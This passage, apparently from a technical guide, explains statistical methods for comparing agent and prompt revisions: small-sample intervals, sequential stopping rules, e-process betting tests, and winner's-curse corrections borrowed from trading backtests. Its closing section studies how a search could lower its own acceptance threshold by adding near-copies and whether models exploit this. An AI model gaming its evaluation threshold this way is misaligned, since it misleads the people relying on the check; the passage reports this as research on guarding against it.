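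A grader that agrees closely with people can still need the correction. Arawjo simulated a grader that favoured long answers and used it to test a plainer writing style. The grader's agreement with human scores was 0.83, where 1 is perfect, but its scores showed no difference between the styles. After a correction based on 15 human scores per version, the plain style led by 1.4 points out of 25, close to the true difference of 1.5.

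### Intervals for fourteen successes in twenty

Whichever design the developer uses, the usual formula for a 95% interval is unreliable with so few outcomes. For 14 successes in 20, it gives 0.70 ± 1.96 × 0.102, or 50% to 90%. The formula assumes that observed rates follow a symmetrical bell curve around the true rate, and it estimates the width of that curve from the observed rate. For 19 successes, the interval extends past 100%, and for 20 it has zero width, as if the true rate were known to be exactly 100%. An agent with a true success rate of 90% succeeds on all 20 about one time in eight, which is the main reason its "95%" interval contains the true rate only 88% of the time.

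Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend two replacements that take a line or two of code. The Wilson interval contains the true success rates that are compatible with the data, with the spread calculated separately for each rate. For 14 successes in 20, it runs from 48% to 85%. The Bayesian alternative starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After s successes and f failures, the updated probabilities follow a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution. For the same data this is Beta(15, 7), and its middle 95% also runs from 48% to 85%. For 20 successes in 20, both intervals start at 84%. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage and is wider, at 46% to 88% for 14 successes in 20.

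Many developers use the bootstrap instead, which resamples the observed outcomes to see how much the average moves. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals are usually too narrow for small samples, as did Arawjo. For paired results, Bowyer and colleagues favour a Bayesian method, while Arawjo favours a simpler adjusted formula by Bonett and Price, based on simulations.

The Bayesian method can also give the probability that one version is better, which is what most developers want to know. In the first example, the incumbent settled 13 of 20 requests and the candidate 16. If we assume at the start that every success rate is equally likely, the probability that the candidate is better is about 85%.

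That figure depends heavily on the starting assumption, under which a 40-point improvement is about 60% as plausible as a 2-point one and the probability that the revision does nothing is zero. Suppose instead that the incumbent's true rate is known to be 70%, and that 20% of revisions raise the rate by 5 points, 60% do nothing and 20% lower it by 5 points, as in the earlier calculation. The same 16 successes then give only a 29% probability that the revision helps.

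## Deciding when to stop watching a comparison

The refund shop needs 12 weeks to collect 120 outcomes per version, and few developers will wait that long without looking at the results. Looking is harmless if it can't affect the comparison, but it causes problems if the developer checks every Friday and stops as soon as the difference is significant. This practice is called peeking, or optional stopping.

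If the revision changed nothing, each look at the results is another chance of a false positive. With five looks, a nominal error rate of 5% becomes about 14%, according to Spotify's *Peeking problem*. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (Ludbrook, 2003) reprints figures from a 1969 study by Armitage, McPherson and Rowe, in which the rate is 19% with ten looks, 25% with 20 and 37% with 100. Half of these false positives favour the candidate. A developer who never stops checking is certain to find a significant difference eventually.

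Those figures are for bell-shaped data. The error rate grows more slowly when each pair of outcomes is counted only as a win for one version or the other, because the result can't be significant before the sixth pair, and then only if one version has won all six. A developer who tests after every pair has an error rate of 5.5% after 10 pairs, 11% after 20 and 17% after 50.

A developer can check the results as often as they like if they require stronger evidence before stopping. There are several ways to work out how much stronger it has to be.

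### Wald's test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test was a wartime method for testing munitions, and Ludbrook notes that it stayed classified until after the Second World War. It compares two specific hypotheses. Suppose the developer knows the incumbent's true success rate is 70% and hopes the candidate's is 85%. After each request the candidate handles, the developer updates the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results so far would be at 85% than at 70%. The ratio starts at 1, and each success multiplies it by 0.85/0.70 ≈ 1.21, while each failure multiplies it by 0.15/0.30 = 0.5.

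The developer adopts the candidate if the ratio rises to an upper boundary A and rejects it if the ratio falls to a lower boundary B. Let α be the acceptable chance of adopting a candidate whose true rate is still 70%, and β the acceptable chance of rejecting one whose rate is 85%. Any sequence of results that ends at A is A times as probable at 85% as at 70%. Together, the sequences that end in adoption have probability 1 − β at 85% and α at 70%, so A must be about the ratio of the two. The same reasoning gives B:

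A ≈ (1 − β)/α  and  B ≈ β/(1 − α)

With α = 5% and β = 20%, the boundaries are 16 and 0.21. Fifteen straight successes are enough to adopt the candidate, and each failure adds between three and four to the number of successes required. Three failures among the first five requests are enough to reject it.

On average, the test needs about 30 requests if the candidate's true rate is 85% and a little over 20 if it is 70%. A fixed-sample test with the same error rates needs about 50.

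Wald's test has no maximum length, but this is less of a problem here than *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests. The paper suggests that this may be why clinical trials seldom use the test, since it might never end if the true effect lies between the two hypotheses. Here, the test takes only about 40 requests on average even in the slowest case, a true rate of about 78%, where the ratio tends neither up nor down. The developer can also set a limit and keep the incumbent if the test reaches it.

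The assumption that the incumbent succeeds 70% of the time is a bigger problem. If a month of easier tasks raised both versions' success rates to 78%, the developer would adopt a candidate that is no better than the incumbent more than a third of the time. Running both versions at once avoids this, but the test then has to compare them with each other instead of with a fixed rate.

### Planned looks

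A group-sequential design sets the total number of outcomes and the number of looks in advance. It uses a stricter cut-off at each look to keep the chance of a false positive over the whole comparison at 5%. McPherson showed in 1974 that for ten looks, a cut-off of 1.07% each time is enough (James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*).

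Pocock's rule uses the same cut-off throughout. The O'Brien–Fleming rule is very strict at first and relaxes later, and the Haybittle–Peto rule uses a cut-off of 0.001 until the last look. *Chapter 11 Sequential methods and trial protocols*, from a university course, gives the cut-offs for five equally spaced looks:

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0158 | 0.000005 | 0.001 |
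| 2 | 0.0158 | 0.0013 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.0158 | 0.0085 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.0158 | 0.0228 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.0158 | 0.0417 | 0.05 |

Suppose the refund developer plans to collect 120 outcomes per version and checks the results after every 24. At the second check, the candidate has settled 43 of 48 requests correctly and the incumbent 34 of 48. The P value is about 0.02, so a developer using the usual cut-off would stop and adopt the candidate, but the comparison would continue under all three rules.

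Extra looks raise the maximum sample size. In the course's example, a trial with one look needs 168 patients, while Pocock's rule needs up to 200 with five looks and 220 with ten. The O'Brien–Fleming rule raises the maximum much less, because its last cut-off is close to 0.05.

*Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) describes a heart drug trial with 3,837 patients that used this rule. The organizers wanted a rule that was strict early on, partly because a trial's first patients may not resemble later ones. A monitoring board planned seven looks at the data. At the sixth, the test statistic was 2.82, above the boundary of 2.23, and after much discussion the board stopped the trial almost a year early.

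The board's meetings followed the calendar, so the number of new deaths between looks varied, although the rule assumed equal steps. Lan and DeMets solved this with alpha spending. The developer chooses a function α(t) that gives how much of the 5% allowance the comparison may have used by the time a share t of the planned outcomes has arrived. Two common choices are

O'Brien–Fleming type: α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(1.96/√t)

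Pocock type: α(t) = 0.05 × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below x. Halfway through, the first function has used 0.6 percentage points of the 5 and the second has used 3.1. At each look, the developer may spend whatever the function has released since the last one. Software turns that amount into a cut-off, allowing for the data that the two looks share.

The shop has to choose only the function and the planned total in advance, so it can check the results after a quiet week or a busy one. A developer could abuse this by scheduling extra checks whenever the candidate is ahead. DeMets and Lan report that such timing makes little difference with the usual functions, but that the most determined abuse can double the error rate.

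### Betting on the candidate

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that stays valid however often the developer checks it and whenever they stop. The developer doesn't have to decide in advance how many outcomes to collect or when to check them. ZayxShawn's *PACE* uses a simple e-process as its acceptance test, to avoid adopting useless prompts.

The test runs both versions on the same cases and ignores cases where both succeed or both fail. The developer starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets half of the current wealth on the candidate in each remaining case. Wealth grows by half if only the candidate succeeds and falls by half if only the incumbent does. The developer adopts the candidate when wealth reaches 20 and rejects it if the cases run out first.

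If the two versions are equally good, each is equally likely to win a disagreement. Average wealth after the next disagreement is then 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 times its current level, so the bet breaks even on average. If the candidate is worse, the bet loses money on average.

Ville's inequality limits the chance that the developer's wealth grows large by luck alone. If wealth starts at 1, never goes negative and doesn't grow on average, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To see why, suppose the developer bets on a useless candidate and stops as soon as wealth reaches 20, which happens with probability c. The developer's average final wealth is then at least 20c. No stopping rule can make a fair game profitable on average, so this average can't exceed 1, and c is at most 1/20. The 5% limit therefore holds however often the developer checks the results.

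Seven straight wins bring wealth to 17.1 and eight bring it to 25.6, so adoption takes at least eight wins. With one loss, nine wins bring wealth to only 19.2, so the developer needs ten, which bring it to 28.8. Each further loss adds between one and two wins to the number needed.

Ludbrook used a Wald-style sequential test to compare a chemical solution with rainwater for keeping cut roses fresh. The solution did better in every pair but the fifth, and the test stopped after the eleventh. The betting test would have stopped at the same pair.

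In the earlier replay of 100 stored refund requests, the candidate alone was right on 14 and the incumbent alone on 4. McNemar's test gave a P value of 0.031, but the betting test's final wealth is 1.5¹⁴ × 0.5⁴ ≈ 18.2, just short of the 20 needed to adopt the candidate. The betting test requires stronger evidence because it allows stopping at any point. If the four losses had come last, the developer would have adopted the candidate after eight straight wins, before seeing any of them. Ville's inequality limits the risk of wrongly adopting a candidate even when the developer stops early like this.

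The 5% is the chance of adopting a useless candidate. A conventional two-sided test at 0.05 falsely shows an improvement only 2.5% of the time, and matching that rate requires a wealth threshold of 40. The limit applies to each candidate separately, so a developer who tests many will make more errors in total.

The shop can use the same test on live requests by pairing each one the candidate handles with one the incumbent handles in the same block. The pairs must be independent, so the developer should make only one bet per incident. If one faulty kettle produces five disagreements that all go the same way, five wins multiply wealth by 7.6 even though they amount to only one independent result.

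### How much to bet

A larger bet reaches a wealth of 20 sooner when the candidate is much better, but loses more at each setback. The table shows roughly how many disagreements it takes, on average, to reach 20. A dash means that wealth tends to shrink, so the developer will adopt the candidate only after a lucky start.

| Share of wealth bet | Straight wins needed | Candidate wins 60% | Candidate wins 75% | Candidate wins 90% |
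|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17 | 150 | 37 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 8 | – | 23 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 5 | – | – | 9 |

With a bet of half, wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of disagreements. A replayed revision that fixes 14 requests and breaks 4 easily passes that threshold. Passing it is harder with live pairs, because the outcomes of two different customers' requests often differ for reasons unrelated to the revision. If the true success rates are 70% for the current version and 80% for the candidate, the candidate wins about 63% of live disagreements, and wealth tends to stay flat. With a bet of a quarter, wealth would reach 20 after about 225 pairs, or 22 weeks at the shop.

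If the candidate wins a share q of disagreements, wealth grows fastest when the developer bets a fraction 2q − 1 of it each time. A win then multiplies wealth by 2q and a loss by 2(1 − q), which is Wald's likelihood ratio for a win rate of q against 50%. *PACE*'s bet of half is therefore ideal for a candidate that wins 75% of disagreements. A developer who doesn't know what q to expect can divide the starting wealth between several bet sizes and add up the results, since a mixture of fair games is still fair. The developer can also change the bet based on past disagreements, as long as they set it before seeing the next one.

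*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses a likelihood ratio within a single task to decide whether an agent's run is heading for failure. After each step, it compares an automatic checker's scores with those typical of failed and successful runs. On one dataset, stopping the unpromising runs kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens. The ratio has to be estimated from past runs, so Ville's threshold does not apply automatically, and *E-valuator* sets its own threshold from further runs. The betting test avoids this problem because a useless candidate's chance of winning a disagreement is known to be at most one half.

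### Intervals that survive repeated checking

An ordinary 95% interval has the same weakness as an ordinary P value. It covers the true rate 95% of the time if the sample size is chosen in advance, but not if the developer keeps checking the interval and stops when it looks good. *CELEUS* (2026), which applies e-processes to language-model evaluation, points out that many methods for efficiently choosing test cases produce intervals with this weakness.

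A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each outcome, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. Hsu and Shekhar build theirs by running a betting test against every possible success rate. Each interval contains the rates whose test values have not yet reached 20.

For 14 successes in 20 requests, a simple confidence sequence that gives equal weight to all possible success rates produces an interval from 37% to 92%. The Wilson interval for the same data runs from 48% to 85%. The confidence sequence is about one and a half times as wide because it stays valid when checked after every request.

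Tracking more confidence intervals requires more outcomes. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) compares one confidence sequence for an overall difference with separate sequences for each of J groups of cases. In a simple symmetrical case, keeping all the separate guarantees multiplies the number of outcomes needed by at least about J. A developer who only has to decide whether to adopt a refund prompt should therefore track the overall difference rather than a separate difference for each of five categories of request.

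### Giving up on a candidate

Most revisions don't help, so a rule for abandoning them can save more time than a rule for adopting good ones quickly. Stopping for futility means ending a comparison because it is unlikely to show a worthwhile improvement.

One common rule uses conditional power, the probability, given the data so far, that the comparison will end in a significant result. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, say that trials typically stop when it falls below 10% or 20%. Suppose the refund developer hoped for a 15-point gain and is halfway through a comparison of 120 outcomes per version. Assuming that gain appears in the second half, conditional power is about 21% if both versions have settled 42 of 60 requests correctly. If the candidate has settled only 39, it is about 8%, and the developer should stop the comparison.

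Conditional power depends heavily on what the developer assumes about the second half. If the developer assumes instead that the versions are equally good, as the first half suggests, the tied comparison has a conditional power of only 0.3%. The plan should state which assumption applies.

Giving up early can't increase false adoptions, because it only leads to keeping the incumbent. But it reduces power, since some good candidates start badly. Ciolino and colleagues recommend treating futility rules as advice that other information can override. Overriding a futility rule is safe as long as the cut-offs for adoption don't depend on the developer obeying it.

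Wald's test has a built-in futility rule: its lower boundary stops comparisons that are unlikely to succeed. The developer can add a futility rule to the betting test, which doesn't come with one. For example, if wealth has fallen to 0.25 and at most ten disagreements remain, there is no point in continuing, because even ten straight wins would raise wealth only to 14.4.

Withdrawing a candidate for harm requires less evidence than adopting it, because the developer loses little by going back to the incumbent. The developer can keep a second account that bets on the incumbent, and withdraw the candidate when that account reaches 5. Four straight losses for the candidate are enough to reach that threshold. By Ville's inequality, a candidate that is no worse than the incumbent has at most a 20% chance of being withdrawn this way, which may be an acceptable risk when customers' money is at stake.

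Medical trials also use different standards for benefit and harm. DeMets and Lan describe a trial of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, which ended after fewer than 10% of the expected events because the drugs proved unexpectedly harmful. Alpha spending had let the monitoring board examine the data at unscheduled times.

### Late outcomes

If the shop learns about fraud only after a month, about 40 outcomes per version are still uncertain at every look. Counting them before they are settled can favour the wrong version. A candidate that approves doubtful claims gets its successes immediately and its failures four weeks later, so it appears strongest at the first looks. The developer should count each request only when it reaches a fixed age, such as 30 days, and apply that age to both versions, so that when a request is counted doesn't depend on its result.

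Delayed results also reduce what early stopping can save, because requests keep arriving while the developer waits for the results needed to decide. Ciolino and colleagues give the example of a Brazilian stroke trial that planned to enrol 690 patients and measured disability after 90 days. The trial crossed its stopping boundary when 174 patients had results, but 221 had joined by the time enrolment ended. The extra patients confirmed the finding, with an odds ratio in favour of the treatment of 2.24 at the interim analysis and 2.28 with everyone included.

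The plan should cover how to handle outcomes still pending when a comparison stops. A developer using the betting test can keep betting on them as they arrive, because the guarantee still holds after wealth first reaches 20. With a group-sequential design, the late outcomes belong in the final estimate of the improvement.

### Why early winners look too good

A comparison that stops early for success usually exaggerates the improvement, because a lucky run helped trigger the stop. In the refund comparison with five looks and Pocock's rule, suppose the incumbent has settled 17 of 24 requests at the first look. The candidate can win at that point only by settling all 24, an apparent gain of 29 points. If the true gain is 15 points, a win at that look will make it appear nearly twice as large.

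The university course simulates trials with ten looks under Pocock's rule and a true effect of 0.35 standard deviations. The estimated effect averaged 0.53 in the significant trials, about one and a half times the true effect, and 0.45 across all trials. Stopping for futility makes the estimate too low instead, because it stops candidates during an unlucky run.

Statistical corrections exist, but people rarely use them, according to the course. A developer who needs a reliable estimate of the gain can keep sending some requests to the incumbent after adopting the candidate, and calculate the gain using only outcomes collected after the switch.

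### Whether the stopping rule should matter

Many Bayesian statisticians deny that peeking is a problem. A Bayesian starts with prior probabilities for each possible success rate and updates them according to how probable the data are at each rate. The developer's reasons for stopping don't affect this calculation, provided those reasons depend only on the data. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, uses this principle, called the Stopping Rule Principle, to justify ending evaluations as soon as the estimates are precise enough.

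Ordinary P values can look odd from this point of view. Suppose a candidate wins nine disagreements and loses three. If the developer planned to stop after 12 disagreements, the one-sided P value is 0.073. If the developer planned to stop at the third loss, it is 0.033. The two cases have the same requests and results, and differ only in what the developer would have done if the results had been different.

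Frequentists reply that a developer who stops at a favourable moment will adopt more useless revisions, whatever statistic they calculate. DeMets and Lan make this point about repeated analyses, both frequentist and non-frequentist. If a developer starts by treating every win rate as equally likely, and adopts a candidate as soon as the probability that it is better reaches 95%, four straight wins are enough to reach that threshold. A developer who follows this rule for up to 20 disagreements will adopt a useless candidate about 17% of the time.

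A Bayesian can answer that this developer used the wrong prior, because it gives no probability to revisions that do nothing. If the prior matches the real mix of revisions, then 95% of the candidates adopted at exactly a 95% probability of being better will be better, no matter when the developer stops. This argument is sound, but nobody has a reliable prior for agent revisions, and Ville's inequality holds without one.

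A Bayesian can also use the betting test. If each bet is half the current wealth, the wealth is also the factor by which a Bayesian should multiply the odds that the candidate wins 75% of disagreements rather than 50%. If one revision in five is that good and the rest are useless, the odds start at 1 to 4. At a wealth of 20 they become 5 to 1, a probability of 83%.

The coverage of Bayesian intervals also needs checking. In one of Pilditch's simulations, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes the gap to small samples, not early stopping, but a developer with 20 outcomes a week also has small samples.

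### How many outcomes each method needs

The table compares the methods for a candidate that raises the refund agent's true success rate from 70% to 85%. Each method has a 90% chance of adopting that candidate and at most a 2.5% chance of adopting a useless one. The group-sequential rows use three looks and the sample-size ratios from the university course. The last two rows are approximations for live pairs. The betting test uses a bet of 0.42, a wealth threshold of 40 and a limit of 225 pairs.

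| Method | Maximum outcomes per version | Average if the gain is real | Average if the revision is useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test at the end | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Pocock | 180 | 115 | 180 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 160 | 125 | 160 |
| Wald's test | No limit | 95 | 60 |
| Betting test | 225 | 110 | 225 |

Wald's test does best because it can stop in either direction. The last column matters most when most revisions are useless. At ten outcomes per version a week, Wald's test drops a useless revision after about six weeks. Adding a futility rule would improve the other methods' results in that column but reduce their power somewhat. However, this version of Wald's test is designed to detect a 15-point gain, and it will usually reject a revision that adds 5 points. The betting test suits a developer who can't commit to a schedule for checking results or a total number of outcomes. A developer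 who can commit to both, and wants little risk of a longer comparison, is better served by the O'Brien–Fleming rule.

Research on language-model evaluation shows larger savings, mostly because the tests start with more data. Pilditch's method removed 57% to 97% of 2,000 planned trials in nine settings, but it stops when a single model's score is precise enough and doesn't compare two versions. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026), e-processes sometimes reached a conclusion after 20 observations. The auditors were deliberately searching for groups of cases on which a system fails badly, and large failures take few observations to detect.

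The closest comparison is *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026), which applied Pocock's method to 1,000 pairs of models on a benchmark of 14,400 examples. The method usually saved at least 60% of the examples when the models were more than 2 points apart, but pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the whole benchmark. Many of these close pairs finished early too when the test could also stop once it was clear that the two models were within 2 points of each other.

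In another simulation, a team replaces its model only if the new one is at least 2 points better, and stops the comparison when that looks unlikely. These comparisons used 63% of the benchmark on average, or about 9,000 examples. The refund shop would need more than eight years to receive that many requests.

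## Discounting the best of many variants, as trading researchers do

Developers often write several candidates and keep whichever scores best. The more candidates they try, the more likely it is that one scores well by luck. Suppose the refund developer writes ten new prompts and tries each on 20 requests, and all ten have a true success rate of 70%. On average, the top scorer will settle 17 of its 20 requests correctly, or 85%. If the developer adopts that prompt, it will still average 70% on new requests.

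The best-scoring of the ten variants has usually been lucky, so its score overstates its true performance. This is called the winner's curse. Each score is an unbiased estimate on its own, and the bias comes from picking the highest.

The size of the bias depends on the noise in each score and the number of variants. If we draw N independent values from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the largest will average about

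K(N) ≈ (1 − γ)Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γΦ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

Here Φ⁻¹(x) is the point with a share x of the bell curve's area to its left, e is about 2.718 and γ, the Euler–Mascheroni constant, is about 0.577. On average, one draw in N exceeds Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N), so the largest draw tends to fall near or above that point. The second term allows for the occasional very large draw. For ten draws, the two Φ⁻¹ values are 1.28 and 1.79, and the formula gives 1.57, compared with an exact value of 1.54.

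With 20 outcomes, a prompt's score has a standard error of 10.2 points, so the best of ten should score about 70 + 1.54 × 10.2 ≈ 86%. The exact average is slightly lower, at 85%, because scores can't go above 100%. The table gives exact averages for other numbers of prompts.

| Equally good prompts tried | Average score of the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 5 | 82% |
| 10 | 85% |
| 20 | 88% |
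| 50 | 91% |
| 100 | 93% |

The first few extra prompts cause most of the inflation in the best prompt's score. They also make any significance test that ignores them unreliable. A single prompt with a true success rate of 70% has a 3.5% chance of settling 18 or more of 20 requests correctly, but the chance that at least one of ten such prompts does so is 30%.

### Backtests and how long they need to be

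Trading researchers have this problem on a much larger scale, because trying another strategy takes almost no effort. A backtest simulates how a trading strategy would have performed on past prices. Researchers usually summarize the result as a Sharpe ratio, which is the strategy's average excess return over a risk-free asset, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. A strategy that beats government notes by an average of 10 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 points, has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.

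Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, used the formula for K(N) to work out how much data a search needs. If a strategy has no real edge, its Sharpe ratio measured over y years varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√y. The best of N useless strategies will therefore have a Sharpe ratio of about K(N)/√y. To keep that average down to some level S, the researcher needs a backtest of at least

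y ≈ (K(N)/S)² years

For 45 strategies, K(N) is 2.24, so it takes five years of data to keep the best useless strategy's Sharpe ratio down to 1 on average. With that much data, the best of 45 useless strategies reaches 1 in about 44% of searches, and the best of 200 does so in about 92%. Bailey and colleagues therefore put it too strongly when they conclude that anyone who tries more than 45 independent strategies on five years of data is "almost guaranteed" to find a worthless one with a Sharpe ratio of 1.

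The same reasoning applies to prompts. If ten prompts make no difference to the success rate, each needs 0.21 × (1.54/0.05)² ≈ 200 outcomes for the top scorer to look only 5 points better than it is. That is 2,000 outcomes in all, or almost two years of the shop's requests.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Few researchers can wait for more data, so they discount the winner's score instead. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct it both for the number of strategies tried and for returns that don't follow a bell curve. The researcher first calculates the Sharpe ratio that the luckiest of N useless strategies would be expected to reach:

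S₀ = √V × K(N)

V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios of all the strategies tried. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then

DSR = Φ[ (S − S₀)√(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃S + (g₄ − 1)S²/4) ]

where S is the winner's Sharpe ratio, T is the number of returns, g₃ is their skewness (how lopsided they are) and g₄ is their kurtosis (how often extreme values occur). In this formula S and S₀ are measured per return, for example per day. For returns close to a bell curve the denominator is near 1, and the formula reduces to about Φ[(S − S₀)√y] with annual Sharpe ratios. The usual requirement is a DSR of at least 0.95.

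In *What survives honest evaluation?* (Gençay, 2026), a language model proposed 100 trading strategies for US stocks, and software tested them on prices from 2017 to 2021 and recorded every trial. The best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the stocks. After 102 recorded trials, S₀ was 1.21, so the DSR was about Φ(0.48 × √5) = 0.86, too low to pass. From 2022 to 2025, the strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.18 and earned 4.7% in total, while holding the stocks earned 40.8%.

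The 0.95 requirement is much stricter than an ordinary 5% test, because the winner has to beat the expected best score by a clear margin. The best of 100 independent useless strategies, tested on five years of data, will pass less than once in 500 searches. But a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, which would be very good, has only about a 3% chance of passing, so a failed test is weak evidence that a strategy is worthless.

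The economist Halbert White's reality check, published in 2000, resamples past returns many times to estimate how often the best of all the strategies tried would do this well if none of them beat the benchmark. Another approach is to require stronger evidence from every new result. A t-ratio is an estimate divided by its standard error, and a value of 2 corresponds to a P value of about 0.05. If a researcher tests 100 useless variables, about five will have t-ratios of 2 or more, or -2 or less. Harvey, Liu and Zhu argued in 2016 that after hundreds of published attempts to predict stock returns, a new one should need a t-ratio of at least 3. *Backtesting* (2015), by Harvey and Liu, replaces the common rule of halving any reported Sharpe ratio with a discount that depends on the number of tests.

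### Checking whether winners keep winning

Researchers can also hold back part of the data and test the winner on it. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, object that this works badly for small samples. Splitting the data leaves too little to choose a winner well and too little to test it conclusively, and a different split might give a different answer. They cite advice not to use the method with fewer than 1,000 observations. They also object that it ignores the number of strategies tried. That matters if researchers reuse the same held-back data, but a single test of a single winner is unbiased however many strategies it beat.

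Their alternative, combinatorially symmetric cross-validation, uses every part of the data for both purposes. Suppose the refund developer replays four batches of ten stored requests through three prompts, with these numbers of successes:

| Prompt | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 30 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 27 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 27 |

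There are six ways to choose two batches and leave the other two for testing. For each split, the developer picks the prompt with the most successes in the chosen batches and ranks it against the others in the test batches. In two splits the winner comes last in testing, prompt A when batches 1 and 2 are chosen and prompt C when batches 3 and 4 are chosen. In the other four, prompt A wins both halves. The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is the share of splits in which the winner ranks at or below the median in testing, here 2/6, or 33%. With the recommended 16 blocks instead of four, there are 12,870 splits.

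If all the variants are equally good, the PBO averages about 50%, so a value near 50% means picking the winner is no better than picking at random. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting a strategy when the PBO is above 5%.

The PBO only measures whether the winner keeps its rank. The strategy that collapsed in Gençay's test came from a search with a PBO of 1%. Most of the other strategies lost money, so the winner still ranked above them after losing its own edge. A prompt that reliably beats nine bad prompts would also get a low PBO, even if it were worse than the incumbent.

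### Strategies found by language models

The number of trials matters even more when a language model does the searching, because it can propose and test a hundred strategies before anyone sees a result. Few researchers report this number. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) audited 91 papers on trading with language models, after fixing the list of papers, the coding rules and five hypotheses in advance. Of the 75 papers with a trading test, 23 gave a number of trials and 7 reported a result corrected for the number of tests. But 13 of the 23 had counted only repeated runs of a single configuration, which show how much one strategy's results vary but not how many strategies the researchers tried before choosing it.

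Half the papers also deducted no trading costs, and the median test covered 12 months. In 51 papers, the test period might have overlapped the model's training data, and a model can appear to predict prices that were already described in that data. Only one of the 51 used a control that Zhang accepted. Language models coded the papers for the audit, although a script checked that each supporting quotation was real. A second coder rechecked 18 papers and agreed on the trial counts in 89% of them. Zhang also sells research tools in this field.

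Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) closely read 18 selected studies for *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* and found no correction in any of them for the number of configurations tried. FinMem's developers, for example, chose the trading agent's risk setting by picking the one with the highest return in the test period itself. They also ran five repeats and a significance test, but neither corrects for that choice.

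When researchers apply the corrections, very few strategies pass. Gençay repeated the 100-strategy search with a second company's model. The Sharpe ratio of that model's best strategy fell from 0.44 to −0.33 on later data. No strategy found by either model passed with the corrections applied. Two passive investments, an S&P 500 fund and an equal mix of 39 funds, did pass a test on nine years of later data, so the test doesn't reject everything.

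Five shorter searches all settled on the same kind of strategy, and their winners made money on later data, with Sharpe ratios between 0.59 and 0.70. None passed, because their DSRs on the earlier data were only 0.15 to 0.29. The searches used the same prices, so their agreement isn't independent evidence, but the strategy may still have had a real edge. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 would need about 11 years of data to reach a t-ratio of 2.

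Discounting for the number of trials can't correct a faulty measurement. Gençay deliberately gave a strategy access to the next day's return, and it scored a Sharpe ratio of 35 and a deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) of 1.00.

In *Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026), a model proposes trading rules, but fixed code decides which ones pass, and each campaign can use its final test period only once. In one campaign, the model found a rule for selling options on Mondays and Tuesdays. Its Sharpe ratio was 2.94 in the discovery period and 3.34 in the confirmation period, but 0.26 in the final test period. Across about two dozen campaigns, two findings met the standards set for them in advance. Zhang presents both as research results rather than strategies.

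The fixed code also missed some errors. In a search of 232 simple rules, four passed the discovery stage, including buying after a 20-day fall and buying after a 20-day rise. If a rule and its opposite both work, the rule isn't responsible, and here the market had been rising. A developer tuning a refund agent can use the same check. If a longer apology and a shorter one both seem to raise the success rate, the week's requests were probably easy.

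### Searches that discount their own results

A tuning program could apply the discount while it searches, accepting a candidate only if it beats the score expected from luck alone. Gençay's later paper, *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026), tests this rule in 53 searches of about 100 strategies each. The program reported a winner in all 16 searches without the rule, but reported that nothing qualified in 36 of the 37 searches with it. In all 53 searches, the selected strategy's confidence interval on later data included zero, though the intervals were wide enough that they rule out only large edges.

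The one acceptance could just as easily be due to chance, though Gençay argues it shows that the rule can discriminate. The 100 strategies in a search were so similar that they behaved like 6 to 8 independent ones. The best of eight useless strategies would beat a threshold set for 100 about 4% of the time, or once or twice in 37 searches. The experiment also didn't include a strategy known to have a real edge, so it can't show how often the rule rejects a good one.

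Putting the threshold inside the search also makes it possible to manipulate. The threshold is √V × K(N), and each new trial changes both factors. Adding a strategy with an average score reduces the variance V, which lowers the threshold by more than the extra trial raises it. Suppose 30 strategies have Sharpe ratios with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the threshold is about 1.04. If the program adds 30 near-copies of an average strategy, the standard deviation falls to 0.35 and the threshold to about 0.82. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.9 would now qualify without having improved.

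When Gençay added 30 such copies to recorded searches, the threshold fell by a median of 0.18. Setting a minimum value for V in advance reduced the fall to 0.05, and allowing the threshold only to rise removed it. The evidence that models exploit this by themselves is much weaker. When the model could see the threshold, 69% of its proposals were near-copies of earlier ones, compared with 65% when it couldn't. Each figure is the median of three searches, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

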